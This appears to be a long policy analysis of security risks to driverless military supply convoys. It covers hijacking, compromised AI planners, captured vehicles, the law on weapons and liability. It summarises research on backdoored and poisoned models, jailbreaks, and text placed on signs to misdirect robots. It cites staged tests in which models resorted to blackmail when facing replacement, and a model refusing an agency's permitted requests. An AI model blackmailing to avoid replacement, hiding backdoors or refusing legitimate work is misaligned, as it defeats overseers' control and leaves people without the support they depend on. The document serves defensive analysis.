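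The figures for four stations hold only if the stations are independent. Four stations that run the same program, check passwords against one list and take updates from one supplier can all fail at once. To get the benefit of four stations, the army would also have to give them different programs, password lists or suppliers. Bates' proposal for several versions of the driving software does this most thoroughly.

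A mixture of central and local control seems most sensible for supply fleets. A centre can fix software and watch for intruders, because both tasks need scarce specialists and an hour's delay in either seldom stops a delivery. The local unit should direct each day's convoys, because it knows which bridges are out and may lose its link to the centre at any time. It should be able to plan and run deliveries alone for some days, using maps and keys it already holds. The centre could also limit how many trucks a single order or update can reach without a second person's approval. This would have slowed Waymo's order to pull over, but it would also slow an intruder.

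Local control of this kind takes practice as well as equipment. Axios reported that some soldiers in the July 2026 exercise kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their new tablets. A supply unit would need a similar backup for its trucks, such as a printed list of each truck's cargo and destination, and staff who have practiced running a convoy from that list before the server fails.

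## Compromised AI controllers

A compromised controller is a planning or driving system that still holds legitimate authority but whose decision-making has been corrupted. The trucks carry out real orders from the right system, sent over the right link. This differs from hijacking, in which an attacker takes command away from the army, and from spoofing, in which an attacker forges messages.

### A rerouted convoy

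Suppose eight driverless trucks are taking fuel to a battalion 30 kilometres north of their depot. After 10 kilometres, the army's planning system sends them a new route, east to a fuel point that closed last month. The system has wrongly rated the northern road as impassable and the fuel point as open. Each truck checks the order before turning:

| What the truck checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the order come from the planning station? | Yes |
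| Did anyone change it on the way? | No |
| Is it a copy of an old order? | No |
| Does the station have authority to change routes? | Yes |
| Is the new destination sensible? | Not checked |

The planning system signs each order after choosing it, so even a bad order has a valid signature. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the order but doesn't affect whether the order is a good one. Formal verification of the truck's software wouldn't help either, because a truck that carries out only authorised orders would still carry out a bad order that the planning system had signed.

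Catching the mistake requires a fact that did not come from the planning system, such as a separate list of open fuel points. A driver who went that way the day before might have known. Investigation is also harder, because the log will show an authorised order from an authorised station. Investigators would need to know which version of the model was running and what data it had at the time.

### Four sources of bad judgement

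An enemy could tamper with a model's training data. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes. The models produced gibberish when their input contained a certain phrase and otherwise worked normally. Producing gibberish is very different from misdirecting a truck, but the result suggests that a larger training set gives less protection than people had assumed.

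A sound model can also receive misleading input while in use. A truck that receives a false satellite position, for example, can check it against its other sensors. A model that interprets pictures and written language is harder to protect because it may draw the wrong conclusion even from genuine input.

Insiders and suppliers can change a model or its instructions directly. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Grok was not controlling anything, but the case otherwise fits the definition of a compromised controller well, because users were connected to the genuine service over a genuine connection.

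The fourth source of compromise does not involve an enemy. Models make mistakes, as Waymo's did when its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Some researchers also worry that a model could pursue aims its developers did not intend. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers handled email for fictional companies, and many resorted to blackmail in some runs when they faced replacement. The researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options. There is no public evidence of a vehicle's driving software behaving this way, and most such software is too narrow for the idea to make much sense.

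These four cases could look the same from the road, with eight trucks turning east in each. An army needs to tell them apart because the remedies differ. Retraining on clean data may remove the effects of tampering, but it won't stop an insider who can change the model again.

### What AI decides in supply fleets today

The danger depends on how much the AI decides. Four kinds of decision matter here: perception, driving, route planning and dispatch.

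Self-driving trucks most commonly use AI for perception, which means recognising what the sensors pick up. The software that chooses speed and steering may have learned components or follow programmed rules. A corrupted decision at this level usually affects one truck for a few seconds, although every truck running the same AI model may make the same mistake.

Route planning and dispatch have wider effects because one decision can move a whole convoy. In the American programmes, staff set routes in advance using planning software such as Neya's. The Army's planned "robotic smart routing network" may automate more of this, but the briefing slides don't specify how it will choose routes or whether it will use a general-purpose model. Ukrainian crews steer nearly all of their ground robots, so AI has little control over where supplies go.

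General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are already in military use for other work. In a case about the AI company Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists what the company's terms allowed the Pentagon to do with its model Claude, including analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. Nothing in the order suggests that Claude directed vehicles.

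Companies are moving in that direction, however. FieldAI's product page, *Field Foundation Models*, advertises a system that divides a high-level mission among different robots according to what each can do. That is dispatch by AI, though FieldAI is selling it to commercial customers. Scout AI, a Californian defence firm, has gone further. Wired reported in early 2026 that the firm had put a large general-purpose model in charge of a self-driving vehicle and two explosive drones in a demonstration, and that they found and destroyed a truck. In 2025, the Army had picked Scout AI, Forterra and Overland AI to fit self-driving software to infantry vehicles.

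No army has publicly said that it uses a general-purpose model to control the movements of a supply fleet in regular service, but given the existing prototypes, that could soon change.

### Experiments on misled robots

Most of the evidence on robots controlled by language models comes from university laboratories. The best-known study is *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, which Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania presented at a robotics conference in 2025. They tested whether a language model would refuse harmful instructions when it controlled a self-driving model in simulation, a small wheeled ground vehicle or a commercial robot dog. The researchers got all three systems to perform every harmful action they tested.

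Although the wheeled vehicle is a UGV, the study doesn't closely match an outsider's attack on an army truck, because the researchers could give the robots instructions and an outsider normally can't. It is more relevant to a stolen account or a disloyal operator. The study shows that an army shouldn't count on the model to refuse a bad order. The success rate applies only to a short list of actions and to models that have since been replaced by better ones.

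*CHAI* (2025), by Burbano and colleagues, is closer to the problem of misleading input, because the researchers placed misleading text where the models' cameras would see it instead of giving the models instructions as users. In simulated tests, the text misdirected the models in up to 82 per cent of driving trials, 68 per cent of trials where a drone chose an emergency landing site, and 96 per cent of trials where a drone followed an object. It also worked in most trials on a small real car. The ability to read unfamiliar signs makes these models attractive for trucks, but it also lets signs mislead them. Perception software that only sorts objects into categories doesn't follow written instructions, so the result doesn't apply to most of today's military vehicles.

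*BadVLA* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, examined tampering during the training of models that turn camera images and spoken or written commands directly into a robot's movements. The altered models did nearly as well as the originals on normal tasks but failed almost every time a chosen trigger was present. The tests used simulated robot arms, which are a poor stand-in for trucks, but the finding about normal performance matters for any buyer because a model can pass an ordinary acceptance test and still contain a planted fault.

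These results support some claims about supply fleets much better than others:

| Source of corruption | Shown in public | Not shown in public |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered training data | Hidden behaviour in language models and simulated robot arms | An enemy corrupting a military vehicle's training data |
| Misleading input | Misdirected models in simulation and on small robots | A supply convoy misdirected in this way |
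| Insider or supplier | An unauthorised change to a public chatbot | A supplier corrupting a military vehicle's model |
| Error or unintended aims | Driving errors on public roads; blackmail in staged office tests | A vehicle pursuing an aim of its own |

The events in the third column are possible. Armies have good reasons to keep such incidents secret, and few military vehicles so far are under enough AI control for the worst ones to happen. But high success rates in a laboratory don't establish how often an enemy with limited knowledge of a truck's software would succeed against it while it was moving in bad weather.

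### SABER and SAFRON

DARPA's *SABER* programme page similarly describes the security risks of military AI in operation as "largely unknown". It traces research on manipulating AI back to 2014, but notes that the tests usually took place under much more controlled conditions than a battlefield.

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to build a red team that can test AI-enabled ground and air vehicles the US military could deploy within one to three years. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, says in a DARPA article that nobody has fully explored how an enemy could combine different kinds of attack "to cause real harm on the battlefield". He also says there is no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in the field.

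The programme's scope is narrower than its name suggests. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), bidders should expect small models that classify what they sense, not generative foundation models (large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks). Bidders can also assume that the vehicles work independently instead of as a swarm, and cyberattacks on command nodes are out of scope. SABER should therefore produce evidence about perception and driving in the sort of truck the Army is about to receive, but probably very little about a corrupted planner that directs a convoy.

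Each exercise in the programme lasts at least seven days, and the red team gets different amounts of information about the vehicle in different tests. Varying the information should show how much an enemy's success depends on inside knowledge, which single-setting laboratory studies seldom do. The programme does not develop defences, although the red team will share feedback with the people running the vehicles.

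DARPA has released no success rates from SABER. Outsiders may never see much of the results, because taking part in the exercises requires a security clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication.

The second programme, SAFRON (Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments), covers the models that SABER leaves out. It seeks ways to ensure that a robot run by a foundation model does what its operators ask. DARPA considers existing assurance methods inadequate because these robots accept open-ended instructions in ordinary language and work in places that haven't been prepared for them. The agency lists made-up information, false confidence and deliberate manipulation as known problems.

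SAFRON is a small research effort. MeriTalk reports that each selected team would receive up to $300,000 for a year-long study. That could pay for a few researchers, but not for the large trials needed to show whether a truck is safe. The call for proposals closed in January 2025. DARPA still lists the programme as active but has not published overall results.

Both programmes followed earlier work. DARPA (2020) had already described Assured Autonomy, a programme for continually checking that vehicles using machine learning are safe as they operate. Northeastern University's *CONVOY* describes a project on convoys that mix crewed and autonomous vehicles under human supervision. It warns that attacks on the vehicles' decision-making could confuse the people in the team as well as the machines. The page gives the project's aims but no findings. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a broader, more recent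 research programme, set up with the National Science Foundation, to understand and control AI models and make them harder to manipulate.

### How much influence does the supplier have?

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has produced an unusually detailed public record of what an AI supplier can do to a model used by the military. The dispute concerns Claude rather than autonomous trucks, but an army that bought a general-purpose model to plan supply runs would also have to ask what the supplier could do to that model.

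US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

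In a memo, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". If the first claim were true, an AI supplier could stop a fleet while it was on the road.

The evidence in court did not support that claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it was undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The deployed model does not change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the department test before approving. Anthropic also can't see what military users type and has no technical means to enforce its usage policy, which is only a contract term. Much of this is the company's own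 account, from an executive's declaration, but the government did not rebut it and relied on the declaration's description of testing.

The government then changed its argument. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael considered it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in new versions, and by the summer the government's stated concern was a "poisoned" update. That concern is more credible, and it applies to any software supplier, as the SolarWinds case showed. Judge Rita Lin made the same point about defence suppliers in general.

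On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied the company due process, and had no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with believing the company was a saboteur.

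On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the department's decision to exclude Claude. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the opinion cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

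The two rulings concern different laws. The law before Lin defines a supply-chain risk by what "an adversary" may do, while the law before the appeals court refers to "any person". Both mention sabotage, but the second also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The government has also stressed the difference, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The judges disagreed mainly about whether an openly declared restriction can count as such a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

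Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its own suppliers and objects only to the designation. It argues that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract and done the damage in secret instead of refusing in public. This is a reasonable argument about Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't help an army detect a supplier that hides its sabotage.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is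 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For a supply fleet, who wins the dispute matters less than the technical record, which suggests that a supplier influences a model mostly before delivery, through training. This influence can cause failures without any sabotage. According to the record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. A planning model could similarly refuse to route an ammunition convoy and leave soldiers without supplies. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions clearly forbids such a convoy, but a model may refuse requests that its maker's policy allows.

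If the trucks depended on a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier could cut them off, as SpaceX cut off unregistered Starlink terminals. Running the model on the army's own computers prevents this.

The department's testing of new versions would probably catch a model that had become generally worse or that refused common requests, but it is weaker evidence against a carefully hidden fault. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, reported that standard safety training failed to remove hidden behaviours that had been deliberately trained into models. Tests based on normal supply runs might not reveal such behaviour.

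### Human approval

Having a person approve plans, the most obvious defense against a compromised controller, adds little protection if that person's only information comes from the planning system. In the fuel convoy example, an officer who knew that the eastern fuel point had closed would reject the new route at once, but the officer would have to learn of the closure from another source.

People also need enough time to check an automated system's decisions. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew, after the system classified it as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A supply officer reviewing route changes normally has longer, but 20 changes an hour would allow only three minutes for each and leave no time for other work.

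It is also hard to stay alert for rare faults. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a planning system proposes 500 route changes in a month and 5 of them are corrupted. An officer rejects 4 of the 5, but also rejects 2 per cent of the 495 good ones, or about 10. One bad route still gets through, and most of the officer's rejections are unnecessary. After a few months, the officer may well start approving everything. This problem arises whenever good plans greatly outnumber bad ones.

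DARPA plans to score SABER's red team partly on how much it worsens the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle. This is a sensible way to test human oversight, because the supervisor may fail as a safeguard if the AI misleads them.

### Route limits and separate safety software

An army can also restrict where the trucks may go by giving each one a list of permitted roads and delivery points that the planning system cannot change. The closed fuel point would not be on the list, so the convoy would stop at the turning and request a person's approval. The check is simple enough for formal verification, and it works the same way whether the bad order came from tampered data, an insider or an honest mistake.

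The list of permitted destinations and roads has to come from a source separate from the planning system, which could otherwise add a wrong destination and send the trucks there. The list also goes out of date. When a bridge collapses, the only safe detour may be outside the permitted roads, and a convoy waiting under enemy drones for approval to take it is in danger. Route limits also don't prevent a poor choice between two options on the list. They suit supply trucks better than most other military vehicles, though, because a truck usually has only a few legitimate destinations on any day.

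Separate safety software can examine a plan in more detail. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), by Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, tested RoboGuard against the kind of manipulation their group had earlier used on robots. One part of RoboGuard turns general safety rules, such as not blocking an exit, into specific rules for the robot's current surroundings. Another part checks the robot's plan against those rules and changes the plan if it breaks them. In simulation and on a real robot, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92 per cent to under 2.5 per cent, without making the robot worse at safe tasks.

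That is a large improvement, but at 2.5 per cent, one unsafe plan in 40 would still go ahead. The rules also have to cover the specific danger, and a rule against hitting people would not stop a truck from delivering its fuel to the wrong place. RoboGuard also uses a language model to interpret the rules, so an army would want that model to come from a different supplier than the planner, to avoid both failing from the same cause.

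The three replies work best together. Route limits can handle the ordinary runs automatically, so the officer deals only with orders that fall outside them. With perhaps five unusual orders a day instead of twenty an hour, the officer has time to telephone the fuel point and ask whether it is open.

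## Munitions as cargo: consequences, responsibility and rules

The harm from a misdirected or captured supply truck depends largely on its cargo. If an intruder takes command of a self-driving heavy truck, reads its route and load record, and stops it where enemy soldiers can reach it, those soldiers could capture 15 tonnes of water or 15 tonnes of artillery ammunition, depending on the day.

| Consequence | Water | Ammunition |
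|---|---|---|
| Delay | Serious within a day in hot weather, though soldiers may find other water | Serious during heavy fighting, with no local substitute |
| Disclosure | Route, delivery point, rough size of the unit | Route, delivery point, types of gun and rate of fire |
| Loss to the enemy | The truck, and a load of little military value | The truck, and a load that may add to enemy stocks |
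| Danger to people nearby | A heavy vehicle out of its owner's control | The same, plus a risk of fire or explosion |

Ammunition and water differ least in what their load records disclose. At an invented but plausible ration of ten litres per soldier per day, 15 tonnes of water supplies 1,500 soldiers for one day. A water truck's load record can therefore show how many soldiers it supplies, so an army that guarded only its ammunition records could still reveal its troop numbers.

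Munitions differ from other cargo most in the danger to bystanders. A stopped water truck is mainly an obstacle, but if an ammunition truck stops in a town after an intrusion, people may have to leave the surrounding houses while specialists inspect the load. This may be necessary even if the intruder never touched the cargo, and it lengthens the delay.

An incident in an allied country could also have political consequences. Gallego (2026), a US senator's letter to the Pentagon about autonomous weapons, warns that an incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or overflights. That gives an enemy a reason to cause an incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". The same reasoning applies at least as well to an ammunition truck on a public road.

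An army can't easily limit strong security to its ammunition trucks. The Army's heavy truck swaps cargo racks, so the same vehicle, running the same software, may carry water one day and shells the next. The software therefore has to be secure enough for the most dangerous load. The army can still vary the route, the fallback behaviour and when a person must approve a change of plan, depending on the cargo.

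### What a captured vehicle gives away

A captured truck also contains information. To drive itself, it needs a route, a map and a delivery point on board, and it probably keeps a log of recent trips. It also holds credentials, the digital keys it uses to prove its identity to the fleet's servers and to check that its orders are genuine.

If 20 trucks share one key, a captor who extracts it from one truck may be able to read messages meant for the other 19 or impersonate any of them. Separate keys for each truck take more work to issue and track, but a captor who extracts one can impersonate only the captured truck.

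A crew can try to destroy keys and records before capture, but may not succeed. In April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan after colliding with a fighter. The 24 people aboard started destroying secret material, but American investigators later found that they had not finished. A driverless truck has to destroy its keys and records automatically, and it may do so when it has not been captured. If it erases its keys whenever it is jolted or loses contact, hitting a pothole may leave it stranded.

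Storing less data is simpler. The truck could store only that day's route and delete each stretch after driving it, so that a captor learns about one delivery instead of a month of them. It must still store some of the route, because it needs one to drive itself. A remotely steered cart can store much less, since the route may exist only on the operator's screen. Autonomy makes a vehicle less dependent on its control link but exposes more data if an enemy captures it.

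Staff can revoke a missing truck's access by telling the fleet's servers to reject its keys, much as SpaceX cut off unregistered Starlink terminals in Russian hands. However, they first have to realise that the enemy has the truck. With nobody aboard to report, a captured truck and a jammed one may both go silent. An army could suspend access for any truck that has been silent for a set time and restore it after an inspection.

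Keys that expire add protection when nobody notices that a truck has been lost. If each key works for 12 hours and the enemy captures a truck two hours after it leaves the depot, the key becomes useless ten hours later, even if no one has cancelled it. But a truck cut off by enemy jamming for more than 12 hours can also no longer prove its identity, and someone may have to fetch it.

Neither measure recovers what the captor has already read. If the truck's memory held the location of a battalion's ammunition store, the battalion has to move the store.

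### When a supply vehicle counts as a weapon

An ammunition truck and a truck bringing water to troops are both lawful targets in war because they contribute to military action, but that does not make either one a weapon. The difference matters in the United States because autonomous weapons have their own rules, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09.

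Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before the Pentagon develops it, and a slightly different three must approve it again before soldiers use it. Some kinds are exempt from this review. The directive does not apply at all to some other systems, including unarmed platforms, mines, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

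An unarmed truck carrying shells almost certainly falls outside the directive, because it can't fire them and doesn't choose targets. The best counterargument is the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes a weapon's "means of delivery and deployment" along with related equipment. A very broad reading could include the truck that brings the shells to the gun. But that reading would also include crewed ammunition trucks and perhaps entire depots, and the exclusion of unarmed platforms would then mean very little.

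The Modern War Institute essay proposes sending cargo robots out alongside others that carry AI-assisted turrets against drones. The directive would apply to a driverless truck fitted with such a turret, because the truck would be armed. The truck would still be exempt from senior review if an operator supervised the turret and it fired only at objects, such as drones, to protect the vehicle.

Ukraine's ground robots are harder to classify because one model can do several jobs. The Termit hauls food, fuel and ammunition, but its maker's chief executive told The Insider that a single Termit had laid more than 1,500 anti-tank mines before Russian drones destroyed it. Both armies have also used ground robots to carry explosives to a target and blow up there. The American directive doesn't bind Ukraine, but its categories are a useful test:

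| Use of the vehicle | Is it a weapon? | Treatment under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Hauls water or shells | No | Excluded as an unarmed platform |
| Lays mines | Debatable | Mines are excluded; the position of the vehicle is unclear |
| A person steers it to a target, where it explodes | Yes | Either excluded as a manually guided munition or covered without senior review |
| It chooses a target itself and explodes there | Yes | Covered, normally with senior review |

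The same cart with the same radio could appear in all four rows. Its status therefore depends on its load and its orders for that trip. A security assessment made for cargo runs may be out of date as soon as a unit uses the cart for something else, because an explosion in the wrong place is a much worse failure than a delivery to the wrong place.

Two proposals would shift the definition of a weapon system away from the vehicle. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* similarly expects autonomy to spread across networks of connected machines, which would put pressure on rules written for individual weapons. Neither idea would classify software that only sends shells to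 a gun battery as a weapon. But the Army's new command network combines artillery and logistics data, and the CSIS definition would cover planning software that both chose targets and dispatched the ammunition for them.

### Has the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09?

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. No 2025 revision is public. Congress passed a provision in the fiscal 2026 defence act on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

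In 2026 President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year afterwards. Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece published that week, still treated the update as pending. No public report of a new version appears to have come out by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it, so the 2023 edition is only the latest known version.

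A new edition would matter to supply trucks mainly if it changed the exclusion of unarmed platforms. This seems unlikely, because the public debate has been about how much human control a weapon needs when it selects targets. International rules wouldn't help much either. The talks in Geneva were also about weapons, and in September opposition from the United States and Russia put an agreement in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

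### Who answers for a hijacked truck?

Suppose an intruder takes control of an army's ammunition truck during a war and drives it into a bus, killing civilians. Nobody has publicly reported such a case, so the question of who is legally responsible has to be answered from general rules written for other situations.

**The intruder** has the most direct responsibility. Attacking a military truck is lawful in war, but deliberately driving it into civilians is a war crime. If the intruder belongs to an enemy's armed forces, both the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions make the enemy state responsible as well.

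Responsibility is harder to determine when the hackers are private. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for an armed group's unlawful acts only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal thought "overall control" of an organised group was enough. A government that pays and equips a group of hackers but lets them pick their own targets might be responsible for the bus under the overall control test but not under the effective control test. The International Court kept to its stricter test in 2007.

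Lawyers also disagree about when interfering with a truck is an "attack", a term that triggers many of the rules protecting civilians. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international law experts, defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure people or damage objects. Driving a hacked truck into a bus clearly qualifies, while stopping a water truck for an afternoon probably doesn't. Some experts, however, would count a serious loss of function as an attack even without physical damage. The cargo can therefore affect whether interference is legally an attack, as well as how dangerous it is.

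**The operating state** can be responsible for its own failures, but owning the truck does not in itself make it responsible for the intruder's acts. Its most relevant duty is to take precautions. Additional Protocol I requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations and, "to the maximum extent feasible", to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, for instance by keeping military objectives away from densely populated areas. The Protocol binds Russia and Ukraine. The United States has not ratified it but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

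Routing ammunition around towns is an obvious precaution, but it is less settled whether the duty to take precautions extends to the truck's software. The *Tallinn Manual* says that precautions against cyber attacks could include technical protection, but no treaty sets a cybersecurity standard for vehicles. An army that knowingly sends a poorly protected ammunition truck through a town has arguably failed to take a feasible precaution. The counterargument is that every system has vulnerabilities and the blame belongs to whoever exploits them. The case against the army is strong if the weakness was a default password, which is easy to change, and much weaker if it was an unknown fault in a processor.

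**The commander** is probably the hardest to hold criminally responsible. Command responsibility applies when a superior knew, or should have known, that forces under their control were committing crimes and failed to act. An enemy intruder is not the commander's subordinate, and a truck can't commit a crime. The commander could still face discipline for ignoring a warning about the truck. Just Security finds a similar uncertainty with weapons. If a commander approves a strike on a particular tank formation, the formation scatters, and a drone swarm then unlawfully pursues individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible for what the swarm did.

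The 2026 memorandum doesn't resolve this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads it as placing accountability for military AI within the chain of command. However, the memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders answerable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but doesn't mention battlefield harm.

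The supplier has considerable protection in American courts. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. A firm that hid a known vulnerability in its driving kit would fail the last condition. A firm selling largely commercial software might not meet the first, because the government may never have specified the design in detail.

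Suppliers have a further defence when deaths arise from combat. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Families sued the United States and companies that had supplied the ship's combat system, but in 1992 an appeals court dismissed the claims because the deaths arose from combat. In 1996 the United States paid victims' families $61.8 million in a settlement, without admitting liability. If the hijacked truck hit the bus in a war zone, the victims might well have to rely on a similar payment.

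### Approval and testing before a truck enters service

Unarmed trucks fall outside Directive 3000.09 but are still subject to cybersecurity rules. Under the Pentagon's long-standing approval process, a military computer system needs an authorisation to operate. Staff first judge how much harm a breach could do and choose protections to match. Assessors check that the protections work, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official who rated the Army's command network prototype "very high risk" held this role. Staff then continue to monitor the system. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement process with more automation and continuous monitoring.

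Testing is a separate duty, and it usually begins with a cooperative assessment, in which testers look for vulnerabilities with help from the programme's staff. In a later adversarial assessment, a red team acts as the enemy while soldiers attempt their mission. The adversarial assessment is more informative for a supply truck because it can show whether the fuel still arrives.

For weapons, Directive 3000.09 adds several duties to these general rules:

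- Testers have to repeat cyber tests during development and check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features.
- The service that owns the weapon has to watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for new tests.
- Weapons that use AI must be resilient against spoofing and other enemy manipulation.
- Lawyers have to review the weapon before the Pentagon acquires or modifies it.

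All but the legal review would make sense for a driverless ammunition truck. The directive lists jamming, spoofing, cyberattack and supply-chain infiltration among the causes of failure. But its purpose is to prevent the use of force against unintended targets. Delivering shells to the enemy would be a serious failure, but it would not involve such a use of force.

These rules have gaps for weapons as well. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. This criticism is fair if "protocols" means measurable standards, because the directive requires rigorous tests of AI but doesn't define what counts as passing. The public also seldom learns the results. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review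 of any particular weapon.

The 2026 memorandum covers more than weapons, so its requirements probably apply to the heavy truck's driving software. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. No one can guarantee this against every adversary, since a jammer can degrade a system that needs a radio link. The requirement is more useful as a contract term, because the Army could require a supplier to give up any remote means of switching off the trucks. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI by early October, but allowed agencies to keep them unpublished where appropriate.

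*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the new procedures took effect on 8 September. They could affect the driving kits if suppliers use AI to write updates.

Congress may add more rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository for recording failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to judge whether the systems work against a determined enemy, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

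The biggest gap in the public rules for supply trucks is that no published standard sets how well a truck must resist intrusion before it carries ammunition. The Army may have such a requirement in contract documents or classified test plans. No published rule requires senior officials to review a truck again when its cargo changes from water to shells, either.

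## Are networked driverless convoys more exposed than crewed ones?

The crewed trucks an army already has are one reasonable benchmark for the security of driverless ones. The answer depends on what "exposed" means, because a driverless convoy could be easier to stop, mislead or capture and still put fewer soldiers in danger.

The argument that driverless convoys are more exposed to interference makes five claims:

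1. Removing the driver removes a person who could notice that something is wrong and act on it.
2. Remote command gives an enemy more ways in.
3. Vehicles that share a network can all fail together.
4. A capable enemy can reach that network in wartime.
5. Defences will not improve enough to make up the difference.

The conclusion is no more certain than the least certain of these premises. If an enemy can't reach the network, for example, the extra ways in hardly matter.

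### What a driver contributes

A driver can drag a branch off the road, recognise a wrong turn or refuse an absurd order. If a driverless truck halts at an obstacle that its software can't handle, the trucks behind it may have to stop too, leaving the whole convoy vulnerable, according to RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020), which announced a study for the Army.

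A driver also has a personal reason to be careful. In Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, Ukrainian battalion commander Andrei Kushniarou says he has seen robot operators use the same supply route for half a year, which makes them easy for Russian drones to find. A crew that had to travel the route would probably have changed it sooner.

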